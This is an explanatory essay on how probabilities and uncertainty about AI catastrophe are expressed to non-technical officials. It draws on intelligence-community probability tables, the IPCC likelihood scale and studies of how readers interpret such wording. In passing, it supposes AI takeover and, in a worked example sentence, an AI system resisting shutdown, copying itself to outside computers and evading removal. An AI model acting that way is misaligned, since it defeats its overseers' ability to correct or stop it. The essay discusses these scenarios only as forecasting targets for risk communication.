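# Expressing probabilities and uncertainty about AI risk to non-technical officials

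## What a probability of AI catastrophe does and does not tell an official

Since about 2023, scientists, company executives and campaigners have warned governments that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, and many have given a probability for it. The catastrophes they mean range from an accident or attack that kills thousands to human extinction or humanity's permanent loss of control over its future. The last two are called existential catastrophes, and a person's probability that AI will cause one is informally called p(doom), short for "probability of doom". The audience for these warnings is largely officials (ministers, legislators, civil servants, military officers and diplomats) who must decide or advise on AI without being specialists in it.

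Officials often ask for a probability. At a New York City Council hearing in October 2026, the Speaker, Julie Menin, asked a panel of AI company representatives to quantify the risk in the worst case. Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* reports that Morgan Dwyer, a policy executive at OpenAI, said she did not know. Dwyer added that she did not think it mattered whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, since none of these was remotely acceptable.

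An adviser who tells a minister "There is a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe" has given an exact-sounding figure without saying what would happen, by when, under what conditions, whose estimate it is, or what it is based on.

### Five gaps in one sentence

The probability of an AI catastrophe depends heavily on which event counts as the catastrophe. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* sets out the estimates of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. He gave 11% to most humans dying because of an AI takeover, 22% to a takeover of any kind, and 46% to humanity having somehow irreversibly damaged its future within ten years of building powerful AI. The 46% is the sum of the 22% for takeover, 9% for mass death from other causes that AI sets off, such as a more destructive war, and 15% for other lasting mistakes in a time of rapid change. Two lobbyists could therefore quote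 Christiano accurately to the same minister and give probabilities that differ by a factor of about four.

A probability of catastrophe also depends on the period it covers. In *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), *Financial Times* columnist Tim Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems make the forecasts. They put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. The upper limit for the same event is ten times higher because the deadline is twenty years later. Christiano's ten-year period poses a different problem because it starts when somebody builds powerful AI, and nobody knows when that will be.

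Some probabilities are conditional, meaning they hold only if something else is true. For example, the chance of catastrophe might be 10% if governments do nothing new and 2% if they agree on strong controls. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the unconditional estimate is 6%. A minister deciding whether to back the controls needs the 10% and the 2%, because the difference between them is how much the controls would reduce the risk. The 6% is less useful for that decision because it already includes a guess about what ministers will do.

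The statement "experts say 5%" can hide both disagreement among the experts and the method used to combine their estimates. If five experts say 0.1% and five say 10%, their ordinary average is about 5%, which none of them believes. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean when estimates differ by large multiples. Here that is the tenth root of the ten estimates multiplied together, which is 1%. So the minister could hear 5% or 1% from the same ten people, depending on a choice of method that no one is likely to mention.

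Finally, an official can't tell from a probability alone whether it is based on a count of past cases, a model, a chain of argument, or an impression. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI, recently told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable" and added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate", both quoted by Harford. An official who hears only the first remark would not learn how uncertain Hinton considers such estimates.

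Speakers can fill all five gaps, but the statement becomes long: "Three advisers, reasoning from argument and not from past cases, put at 3% to 10% the chance that AI systems kill more than a tenth of the world's population before 2050, if governments introduce no new controls." In a cabinet meeting, people are more likely to repeat the number with only one or two of its qualifications. Aaron Scher did this on *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), a programme from Washington State's public affairs broadcaster, TVW, when he summarised a survey of AI researchers. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns against building superintelligent AI with present methods. He said the median view (half the answers lie above it and half below) was roughly a 10% chance that AI "kills us all if we keep building it". The event and the source are clear enough, but there is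 no date, and the condition is loose, since "keep building" covers both a reckless race and a slow and careful programme. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10% within the next decade. His figure has a deadline but no condition, and it is one man's opinion. In a briefing note, both figures would probably appear as "10%".

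### Frequency and degree of belief

People use the word probability for two things that officials seldom have reason to separate. One is a frequency, the share of cases in some group in which an event happens. If 50 of every 1,000 houses on a flood plain flood in a typical decade, the probability that such a house floods in a decade is 5%. The group is called the reference class, and somebody has to choose it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives the example of a man who wants to know his chance of living to 80. The answer depends on whether he counts himself among males, non-smokers or male non-smokers, and the statistics don't determine which group is right.

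There are no past cases of AI killing most of humanity from which to calculate a frequency. Someone could instead use a group of similar events, but the estimate would depend mostly on which group they chose, before they considered any evidence about AI. No major new technology has ended humanity, while many encounters between a more capable species and a less capable one went badly for the less capable one.

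The other meaning is a degree of belief, or how strongly a particular person expects the event. Philosophers have traditionally measured it by bets. Someone whose degree of belief is 5% regards 5p as a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if the event happens, and would buy or sell at that price. Betting on the end of the world makes little practical sense, because the winner could not collect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a man in Britain nevertheless placed such a bet during the solar eclipse of August 1999, which would have paid him a million pounds. But a degree of belief can still be defined as the price a person would think fair, even if no one places a bet.

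An adviser's 5% probability of catastrophe is a degree of belief, even if it sounds like something else. Degrees of belief must be consistent with each other, so an adviser who gives 5% to a catastrophe must give 95% to its absence. But a person can hold consistent beliefs that are absurd, so the minister needs some other way to tell a good estimate from a bad one.

### Calibration, and what it cannot check

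The usual test is calibration, or how well stated probabilities match outcomes. Of the things a well-calibrated adviser calls 90% likely, about 90% happen. Suppose the minister's adviser has made ten forecasts on ordinary matters, such as whether a bill will pass by the summer, and gave five events a 20% chance and five an 80% chance.

| Stated probability | Number of forecasts | Events to expect | Events that happened | Share that happened |
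|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| 80% | 5 | 4 | 3 | 60% |

One of the adviser's five forecasts at 20% came true, which is a perfect match. Only three of the five at 80% came true, which makes the adviser look overconfident, but ten forecasts are too few to show much. Even a perfectly calibrated person who makes five forecasts at 80% will see three or fewer come true about a quarter of the time. Well-calibrated forecasts can also be uninformative. Four of the ten events happened, so someone who had said "40%" every time would have been perfectly calibrated without helping the minister tell which four to prepare for.

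Checking the accuracy of 5% forecasts is slow, because on average only one in twenty such events should happen. For human extinction, the check is impossible. If the catastrophe has not happened by 2050, that will not show that a forecast of 5% was wrong, or that one of 0.1% was. Some people have measured records of accuracy on short-term questions, and researchers call the best of them superforecasters. Those records cannot settle whether their skill carries over to an event with no precedent.

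The same 5% estimate can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. Randomness ("aleatoric" uncertainty, to specialists) is chance variation in a known process, and ignorance ("epistemic" uncertainty) is not knowing the process itself. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) illustrates the difference with a die. The player has seen three of its six faces, one with a star and two blank. The roll is random, and the player is ignorant of what is on the three hidden faces. The chance of rolling a star is 1 in 6 (17%) if none of the hidden faces has one and 4 in 6 (67%) if all three do. Looking at a hidden face is worth some effort because it improves the player's estimate, but studying a fully known die will not help the player predict how it will land.

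Lohn argues that ignorance dominates in the case of AI catastrophe and that a single probability conceals how much ignorance there is. The first claim is hard to dispute, since such a catastrophe has never happened and there are no past outcomes to learn from. The second is a fair criticism of a number given alone, but a speaker can answer much of it by explaining the grounds for the number.

### Words, ranges and confidence

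The adviser's 5% is a point estimate, a probability given as a single number. A range, such as 1% to 15%, shows some of the uncertainty if the official knows what its ends mean. They might be the lowest and highest answers from a group of experts, or the limits of one expert's own uncertainty, and the official would need to ask different follow-up questions in each case.

Many advisers avoid numbers and use words or phrases such as "unlikely" or "a serious possibility". Since people read these differently, some institutions publish a likelihood scale, a table that ties such words to numerical ranges, but the scales differ. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, uses a scale set out by Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010). Their *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* defines "unlikely" as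 0 to 33%. *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, defines it as 20% to 45%. A 5% chance is therefore "unlikely" in a climate report but on the border between "almost no chance" and "very unlikely" in an intelligence report. Neither scale includes "plausible" or "cannot be ruled out", which are common in discussions of AI. A speaker can honestly use either phrase for a chance of one in a million or for one above 50%.

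Confidence describes how good the evidence behind a judgement is, not how probable the event is. Anyone can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, even though the outcome is as uncertain as it could be. An estimate that AI catastrophe has a 5% chance might be made with low confidence, meaning that the figure rests on thin evidence and could change a lot in either direction. An official could easily mistake "low confidence" for "improbable", possibly with serious consequences.

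Institutions have found it hard to keep confidence separate from probability. The IPCC's earlier guidance tied "high confidence" to about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct, but also allowed authors to express high confidence that an event was extremely unlikely, such as rolling two sixes in a row. "Extremely unlikely" meant a probability below 5%. Pielke (2011), in *more fun with uncertainty guidance*, turned the combination into a quiz for his readers. A reader who takes both numbers literally could reason that there is an 80% chance that the event's probability is below 5%, and a 20% chance that this judgement is wrong and the probability could be anything up to 100%. The overall chance could then be as high as 24% for an event described as extremely unlikely. Mastrandrea and colleagues dropped the link in 2010 and told authors that confidence "should not be interpreted probabilistically".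 ODNI forbids US intelligence analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. Senior readers had asked about assessments that mixed the two, according to the National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence staff.

### Why the gap between 0.1% and 10% matters

Even for an event this bad, the probability can decide whether a safety programme is worth funding, although Dwyer's position in New York was roughly that the exact figure is beside the point. Suppose a catastrophe would kill one million people in the minister's country, and a £1 billion safety programme would remove a tenth of the risk. If the probability is 10%, the programme lowers it to 9%, which prevents 10,000 deaths on average, at £100,000 each. If the probability is 0.1%, the programme prevents 100 deaths on average, at £10 million each. A finance ministry that pays up to £2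 million to prevent a death would fund the programme in the first case but not the second.

The ministry should pay for the programme if the probability of catastrophe is above 0.5%. Disagreement over whether the true figure is 5% or 10% therefore need not delay the programme, and to that extent Dwyer was right. Disagreement over whether it is 0.1% or 10% does change the decision, and published estimates can differ by even more. Lohn cites two estimates of existential catastrophe from AI, one from a group of sceptics and one from a group of worried experts, that differ by a factor of 250. Even above 0.5%, the probability affects how much to spend, since the same programme prevents twenty times as many deaths at 20% as at 1%. The calculation also relies on a guess that the programme removes a tenth of the risk, and in practice that guess may be less reliable than the probability.

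Governments were acting on uncertain warnings long before they worried about AI. Cases from a 1951 American intelligence estimate about Yugoslavia to the AI reports and testimony of 2026 bear on which words or numbers officials understand as the speaker intended. AI also raises the prior question of whether anyone is justified in giving a figure at all, and whether a poor figure serves an official better than none. Where experts disagree by a factor of 250, or the probability depends on what governments do next, whoever briefs a minister has to convey that without reducing it to "5%".

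## The 1951 estimate on Yugoslavia and the probability tables of intelligence agencies

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies assessed whether the Soviet Union and its satellite states would invade Yugoslavia, a communist country that had broken with Stalin three years earlier. They concluded in a National Intelligence Estimate, a report of their joint judgement to the US government, that an attack that year "should be considered a serious possibility".

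A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent what odds "serious possibility" stood for. Kent belonged to the Board of National Estimates, which had overseen the drafting. He said he personally put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The answer jolted the chairman, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

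Kent then put the same question to his colleagues on the Board. *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) reports that their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%, though all of them had agreed to the same sentence. The office had issued 29 estimates in about five months, and Kent wondered whether its members had been agreeing on words all that time without agreeing on judgements. A vague phrase lets people who disagree sign the same text, so the reader may see a consensus that doesn't exist.

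### Kent's table

Kent thought the first mistake was the word "possibility" itself. He wanted to keep "possible" for events that are neither certain nor impossible and whose odds cannot be estimated from the evidence. It is possible that a three-legged horse will win a race, he pointed out, but the odds against it are plainly overwhelming, and a writer should say so. Adding "serious" to "possibility" implies odds that the writer has not stated. Kent's first rule was therefore not to modify "possible" or its synonyms. By that rule, an adviser who cannot estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe may call it "possible", but not "a very real possibility".

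For events where analysts could estimate the odds, Kent and Max Foster, a lawyer on the Board, drew up a table. They first attached odds to 11 phrases, but found that the evidence could not support such fine distinctions and that words could not convey them. On the second attempt they started from the numbers and kept five grades of probability.

| Chance | Margin (give or take about) | Range this implies | Phrase |
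|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | 100% | Certainty |
| 93% | 6 points | 87–99% | Almost certain |
| 75% | 12 points | 63–87% | Probable |
| 50% | 10 points | 40–60% | Chances about even |
| 30% | 10 points | 20–40% | Probably not |
| 7% | 5 points | 2–12% | Almost certainly not |
| 0% | none | 0% | Impossibility |

Everything between 0% and 100% fell under "the general area of possibility". The margins leave some probabilities without a phrase, notably those between 12% and 20%.

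Kent also listed synonyms, some of which could mislead readers. "We believe" counted as "probable", so a literal reader could take "we believe it likely" to mean 75% of 75%, or about 56%. Kent ruled that only "likely" should count. He saw a worse problem with "unlikely" and "improbable", which he listed as synonyms for "probably not". A 30% chance of something dangerous is important, but a reader who sees "improbable" may well dismiss it. Kent advised using a few more words in such cases.

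### Poets and mathematicians

Some offices pasted the table on their walls, and other staff laughed at it. Kent dropped the idea of printing it at the back of every estimate. He called his firmest opponents "poets" and his own side "mathematicians", and admitted that he meant "poets" as a mild insult.

The poets held that writing about speculative matters can convey only a general sense, and that phrases such as "may well" and "distinctly possible" add nuance that would otherwise be lost. One accused Kent of using artificial definitions to give language false precision. Kent replied that "may well" lets a writer suggest odds he would be embarrassed to state because he lacks the evidence.

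The poets had a better argument, which was that readers who haven't learned the table will interpret "probable" as they always have, however carefully the writer chose it. Kent accepted this and said he deplored it. Printing the number next to the word partly answers the argument. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) found in *Verbal probabilities* that readers' interpretations came much closer to the present US ranges when the text gave those ranges in brackets.

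Both camps struggled when officials demanded estimates that nobody could make. Kent wrote that if analysts called a question impossible to estimate, their customers would ask what they were paid for, or threaten to get the figure from people who knew less. So the analysts supplied figures but called them "assumptions for planning". Once, they had to guess how a foreign country might divide a future stockpile of nuclear material among weapons it had not yet built. They printed a warning in red across each table in case someone separated the tables from the text. Advisers on AI catastrophe face the same demand, and people can just as easily quote their figures without the caveats.

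### The 1976 trial of percentages

In the early 1970s, White House and Pentagon officials complained that intelligence reports didn't make their uncertainty clear enough. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) describes the experiment that followed at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, which Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Ellsworth had pushed for. Lieutenant General Samuel Wilson, who became the agency's director in May 1976, thought that if weather forecasters could use numbers, intelligence analysts could be more precise too.

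From January 1976, analysts put percentages into the text of selected reports to show the probability that a judgement was correct. They added a letter for their confidence in the source material: A for high, B for medium and C for low. At the end of the trial the agency surveyed 750 readers of one of the report series, and 128 replied. Most favoured the percentages, saying that the numbers increased their confidence in the information and made briefings based on it more credible. Few liked the letters. Respondents thought expressions of uncertainty were most useful in reports on current events, less useful in longer-range estimates and least useful in background material.

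This was a weak test. Only 17% of the readers answered, and those who liked the numbers may have been more likely to reply. The agency also asked whether the percentages were useful, not whether readers understood them or made better decisions because of them. Percentages can mislead readers by making a poorly founded judgement sound more credible.

In July 1976 the agency nevertheless extended the percentages to all major judgements in that series and dropped the letters. Some analysts warned that a percentage could suggest more precision than the data or an analyst's hunch about the future justified. Don Mathis, an analyst who wrote such reports, told Marchio that the percentages did not always work well, partly because some analysts had too little training and partly because the agency did not consistently track the judgements' accuracy. Without such a record, nobody could check the analysts'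 calibration.

The practice continued until at least August 1977 and probably for two more years in some form. Marchio found no document that settles why it ended, but he gives most weight to the departure of the officials who wanted it. Ellsworth left in January 1977 and Wilson seven months later. Wilson's successor doubted that putting explicit numbers on uncertainty was possible or useful. There was also little demand elsewhere. Researchers who interviewed 97 producers and consumers of intelligence for an April 1977 study reported that "probably" and "likely" seemed to satisfy them, although these words meant different things to different readers. None of the 97 mentioned the numerical experiments as an example to follow. The two surveys needn't contradict each other, since Marchio observes that defence officials have generally been more willing than other readers to receive numbers.

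### What the estimates left out

*Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2012) examined 379 declassified National Intelligence Estimates from 1964 to 1994. Only 16 (4%) gave any numerical indication of probability, even counting phrases such as "close to even". About 200 (53%) examined a single possibility without explaining the alternatives, and 70 (18%) discussed several outcomes without indicating how likely each was. Friedman and Zeckhauser recommend as a model a 1990 estimate on the crisis in the Soviet Union, which set out four scenarios for the next year in one figure, each with a few lines of explanation and a rough probability.

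They argue that analysts try to eliminate uncertainty when they ought to assess it, and that the usual way of judging analysts encourages this. Commentators often cite an analyst's "batting average", the share of calls that turn out right. Suppose an analyst in early 2012 thought it 60% likely that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, would survive the year in power. If she simply predicts that he will stay, she can expect to score 0.6. If she instead reports a 60% chance that he stays and a 40% chance that he doesn't, and her score is the probability she gave to the actual outcome, she can expect only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. A different scoring rule would remove this incentive to overstate her confidence. If her penalty were the square of the gap between forecast and outcome, it would average 0.24 for reporting 60% and 0.40 for predicting with certainty that he will stay.

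The habit of giving a single conclusion produces two errors. Consequence neglect is ignoring an unlikely event that would matter enormously, while probability neglect is dwelling on a terrible outcome without asking how likely it is. Friedman and Zeckhauser see probability neglect in the 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons programmes. Analysts judged that Iraq had continued those programmes but did not say how likely this was. Policymakers already knew how bad an Iraqi nuclear weapon would be, but they needed the analysts to provide that probability.

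Friedman and Zeckhauser also found analysts using confidence as a substitute for probability. A 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear programme defined the two as different things, then used "we judge with high confidence" to mean that something was very probably true. It used "confidence" this way 19 times in its opening summary and never gave both measures for the same judgement. Elsewhere, the estimate described it as "unlikely" that Iran could enrich enough uranium for a weapon by 2013. That could mean a 10% chance or a 40% chance, with high or low confidence, so a policymaker could read it in four ways that call for different responses. At 40% with low confidence, for instance, it may be worth paying for more intelligence before acting.

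Friedman and Zeckhauser answer the common defence of vague words, that numbers look too precise, by suggesting that analysts state their confidence separately and round most probabilities to the nearest five percentage points. Their logic is convincing, but their counts show only what the estimates omitted, not whether officials would have made better decisions with the numbers.

### The American and British tables today

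US agencies adopted a common table with numbers in January 2015, when ODNI issued the current version of Intelligence Community Directive 203, its analytic standards. The UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out the "probability yardstick" that British agencies use.

| US phrases | US range | UK phrase | UK range (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | above 0% to 5% |
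| Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to below 50% |
| Likely; probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to below 100% |

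Neighbouring US ranges share an endpoint, so a chance of exactly 20% fits two phrases. The UK ranges have gaps of about five points between them, so a British analyst who believes the chance is 22% or exactly 50% has to round it up or down before choosing a phrase. The US table runs only from 1% to 99%, so it has no phrase for a disaster with a chance below 1%.

The biggest practical difference between the American and British tables is just below 50%. An American analyst would call a 40% chance "unlikely", while a British analyst would call it a "realistic possibility", and a minister could easily respond differently to the two. "Realistic possibility" is also the kind of phrase Kent wanted to abolish. The yardstick gives it a range, but this helps only those who know the yardstick, and the range has changed. Ho, Budescu and colleagues, in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate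 science and intelligence analysis* (2015), reproduced an older table from the UK's Defence Intelligence, in which the phrase meant 25–50% and "unlikely" meant 15–20%. They found that the US and older UK tables disagreed on every phrase, and that neither agency had based its table on systematic research. The UK Government says that academic research informed the present terms.

US analysts once defined some of the vague phrases that both tables leave out. From 2005, National Intelligence Estimates included an explanatory box, which Marchio reproduces. In it, "might" meant that analysts could not assess an event's likelihood, and "we cannot rule out" meant that an event was unlikely or remote but worth mentioning because of its consequences. Officials who hear that an AI catastrophe "cannot be ruled out" have no such definition to consult.

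### Keeping likelihood and confidence apart

The 2007 version of the US directive required analysts to state their level of confidence but did not define it, and agencies set their own criteria. NIU traces the ban on combining likelihood and confidence in one sentence to 2013, when Robert Cardillo, a deputy director of national intelligence, ordered that the most senior products state them separately. ODNI extended the rule to all agencies in 2015. An analyst may write, for example, "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow. We have moderate confidence in this judgement".

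Stating likelihood and confidence in separate sentences does not make them independent. NIU calls it nonsensical to say that Sylvania "almost certainly" will invade and then claim low confidence, since weak evidence cannot support near-certainty. An adviser who says with low confidence that there is "almost no chance" of an AI catastrophe makes the same mistake, because that is also a claim of near-certainty.

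British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low based on the information they have, the rigour of their analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They also state what is uncertain and, where appropriate, what would reduce the uncertainty. An official deciding whether to act on an AI warning or wait may find that statement more useful than the rating.

Neither the US nor the UK appears to have revised its probability ranges by October 2026. Two technical amendments to the US Directive 203 covered the office that hears analysts' complaints and annual training. *Intelligence Community Directives*, a list kept by the Federation of American Scientists, showed no replacement in July 2026. ExecutiveGov's *DIA Issues 'Will to Fight' Analytic Guidance* reported in October 2026 that new guidance from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) still directs analysts to follow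 Directive 203. In June 2026, the page for the UK's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* listed no update since March 2025.

Analysts may rarely use the US table. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst who had written and edited thousands of assessments recalled that only a tiny percentage used it, though this is one person's recollection. The former analyst proposed four broader categories, which would make it even harder to tell a 10% chance from a 25% one.

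### Rewriting a sentence about AI

Suppose an adviser writes to a minister: "There is a serious possibility that we could lose control of advanced AI in the coming years." Under Directive 203, analysts should make clear the likelihood, timing and nature of the outcome, and the basis for their uncertainty. A version that meets the standard might read as follows, with a probability invented for the example:

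> It is very unlikely (5–20%) that, before the end of 2035, an AI system will keep operating for 30 days or more while its developer and a national government are trying to shut it down. This assumes that governments introduce no major new controls on the most capable systems, which we expect would lower the chance. We have low confidence in this judgement because we know of no such event and rely mainly on argument and on how AI systems behave in tests. We would raise the estimate if a system copied itself to outside computers and evaded removal for several days.

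The writer first had to decide what "lose control" means. The new wording covers a system that resists being switched off. It leaves out a slower loss of control, in which people come to depend on AI so heavily that they no longer dare to switch it off, even though they could. An adviser who fears that outcome needs a second judgement with its own probability. The writer also had to choose a date, because a forecast about "the coming years" could never be shown to be wrong. The UK Government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (2025) similarly calls for judgements that evidence could contradict, each with a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe.

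Choosing the likelihood is harder. The people who approved "serious possibility" in 1951 could have meant anything from 20% to 80%, and "very unlikely" rules out most of that range. If the adviser had meant 40%, the matching US phrase would be "unlikely", which sounds much milder than the original, so the minister would have to rely mainly on the number in brackets. The estimate also depends on the assumption about government controls, and the minister can ask how much lower the chance would be with them.

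Some advisers will find that their view fits no row of the table. A range of 0.1% to 10%, for example, covers parts of two rows and extends below the bottom of the table, so giving the range directly would be more accurate than picking a phrase. If one adviser's estimate is 2% and another's is 40%, the reader should be told, since ODNI's standards call for analysts to point out significant differences. The Board did not do this in 1951. An adviser who cannot defend any odds can still follow Kent and write that the event is "possible", with no adjective. The minister would then know that the adviser is not giving an estimate, and could decide whether to prepare for the event anyway.

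## The climate panel's likelihood scale and the experiments on its readers

The IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel, assigns numerical ranges to its likelihood terms, much as the intelligence agencies do. Because its reports are public, psychologists have tested its wording on thousands of people. Their results are relevant to any adviser who tells a minister that an AI catastrophe is "unlikely".

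Mastrandrea and colleagues completed the current rules after a meeting in California in July 2010, as guidance for the IPCC's next assessment. Until then, the IPCC's three working groups had expressed uncertainty in different ways. According to the IPCC's *Annex A* (2010), which compares the old rules with the new ones, the group on physical science relied mostly on likelihood, and the group on impacts mixed likelihood with confidence. The group on cutting emissions described only how much evidence there was and how far the literature agreed. That summer the InterAcademy Council, which represents national science academies, reviewed the IPCC's work and recommended that authors give probabilities only for well-defined outcomes backed by enough evidence.

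### Two scales

To reach a level of confidence, authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and then rate the agreement as low, medium or high. The two ratings form a grid of nine squares, with confidence rising from limited evidence and low agreement to robust evidence and high agreement. Authors then choose one of five levels of confidence, from "very low" to "very high". No formula links the grid to the levels, so two teams could choose different levels for the same square. Each team must also write a "traceable account" of the evidence and agreement behind every key finding, so that readers can check the basis for the rating.

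Authors can base a likelihood on statistics, models or expert judgement. Mastrandrea and colleagues defined seven terms and allowed three more, marked with an asterisk below, that appeared occasionally in the previous report.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely* | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not* | above 50%, up to 100% |
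| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely* | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Most of these ranges overlap because the terms set minimum or maximum probabilities. "Likely" means "at least 66%", so authors may use it when their evidence supports only that much, even if the probability could be 95%. An event with a 0.5% chance is unlikely, very unlikely and exceptionally unlikely at once. The IPCC's 2001 table instead gave each term its own band, with "unlikely" at 10–33% and "very unlikely" at 1–10%.

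The overlap makes the terms easier to use honestly but harder to interpret. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors to choose the wording that conveys the most information, so "unlikely" probably doesn't mean 0.5%, but a reader can't infer that from the table alone. Wintle and colleagues remark that the intended meaning of "likely", which extends to 100%, is not intuitive. When authors know enough, the 2010 guidance recommends giving a range such as 90–95% without a likelihood term.

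### When authors may give a probability

The guidance limits what authors can say according to what they know.

| What the authors know | What they may state |
|---|---|
| The process is poorly understood or hard to measure | Evidence and agreement ratings only |
| The direction of a change but not its size | Confidence if possible, otherwise evidence and agreement |
| The size to within about a factor of ten | Confidence if possible, otherwise evidence and agreement |
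| A range | Likelihood or probability if possible, otherwise confidence |
| The probability of an event or outcome | Likelihood, provided confidence is high or very high |
| A full probability distribution | The distribution, provided confidence is high or very high |

An AI catastrophe probably belongs in the first row. Under these rules, a chapter on AI systems escaping human control could report "limited evidence, low agreement" and explain what would have to happen before an escape, but it could not give a probability of 5% or call the event "unlikely". A survey of AI researchers would not change that, because the IPCC accepts formal surveys of experts as a basis for probabilities only where confidence is already high. American intelligence analysts, by contrast, may give a likelihood even when their confidence is low.

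The IPCC's rule protects readers from numbers with little evidence behind them, and it suits climate science, where many findings can meet it. Almost no claim about AI catastrophe would, so an official reading a report that followed the rule would learn that the evidence is thin, but not whether the writers' own guesses were nearer 0.1% or 10%.

Some of the guidance would transfer to AI more easily. Authors may not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know, which would rule out the 50% that people sometimes give when they have no idea. Groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, so Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that members write down their own estimates before the discussion starts. If Kent's Board had done this in 1951, its members would have seen how much their estimates differed before they signed. The guidance also has authors rate their certainty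 about a cause separately from their certainty about its effect. A panel on AI could then say with high confidence that a kind of system would be dangerous, but with low confidence that anyone will build it. The IPCC similarly projects warming for emissions scenarios without assigning probabilities to the scenarios.

### Bargaining over the words

Governments approve the summary of each IPCC report line by line, with the scientists present, and delegates have bargained over how certain it should sound. In Madrid in 1995, before the IPCC had a likelihood scale, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted strong wording about the human influence on climate, and the meeting settled on the word "discernible". In Brussels in April 2007, delegations including China and Saudi Arabia objected to "very high confidence" in a finding that climate change was already affecting natural systems around the world. Some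 scientists protested against proposals to weaken it, and the published sentence gives no level of confidence.

Two cases don't show how often this happens, and scientists can refuse changes that contradict the underlying chapters. But an official who reads only the summary can't tell whether a word was chosen to reflect the evidence or because the delegates could agree on it. Vague words help the scientists agree too, as they helped Kent's Board. Patt and Schrag, in *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*, note that experts who could never agree on a number may still accept "very unlikely", and that without such a phrase they might leave the event out.

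### Readers pull the words towards 50%

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested how people read the scale in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*. They recruited 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, 60% of them students, and showed them 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers moved a slider to the probability they thought it was meant to convey, then gave the lowest and highest values that would fit.

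One group saw only the sentences, and a second could also open the IPCC's table whenever they liked. The other two saw a numerical range printed beside each term, which was the IPCC's full range for one group and a narrower part of it for the other.

| Term | IPCC range in 2007 | Median, no range printed | Median, range printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
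| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without printed ranges, the median reader gave "unlikely" and "very unlikely" the same probability. A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%, and Budescu and colleagues doubted that the IPCC had meant anything so low. When the text included no numbers, 53% of best estimates fell outside the IPCC's range, compared with 41% when it included them. Access to the IPCC's table of ranges helped much less than having the numbers in the sentence.

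Some of the pull towards 50% is unavoidable. A reader who misjudges a term that means 0–10% has little room to guess too low, so scattered misreadings raise the average. The test may also have been harder than the real report. Budescu and colleagues reworded four sentences to balance the terms, and some of the new versions contained double negatives, such as a claim that it was "unlikely that there has not been significant anthropogenic warming". But they found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term, so the double negatives probably explain only a little of the pull.

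The team repeated the experiment on a national sample of Americans in 2012, and the scale did worse. Wintle and colleagues report that readers on average put "unlikely" at 44% and "likely" at 54%, so they barely distinguished the two words. Readers' best estimates fell inside the IPCC's ranges 21% of the time with no guide, 19% with the table and 30% with numbers in the text. Their interpretations also varied with their political ideology and their beliefs about climate change, which suggests that people can read a vague word to fit what they already think.

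A much larger study followed in 2014, with almost 11,000 valid responses in 24 countries and 17 languages. Budescu (2016) described it to an IPCC meeting in Oslo in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*. In every sample, participants took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Some participants had a link to the IPCC's table, which they opened only about one time in eight, while others saw the numerical range printed beside each term. Printing the range raised agreement with the IPCC's scale from 27% to 40%, according to Wintle and colleagues. It also made the terms' meanings more similar across languages.

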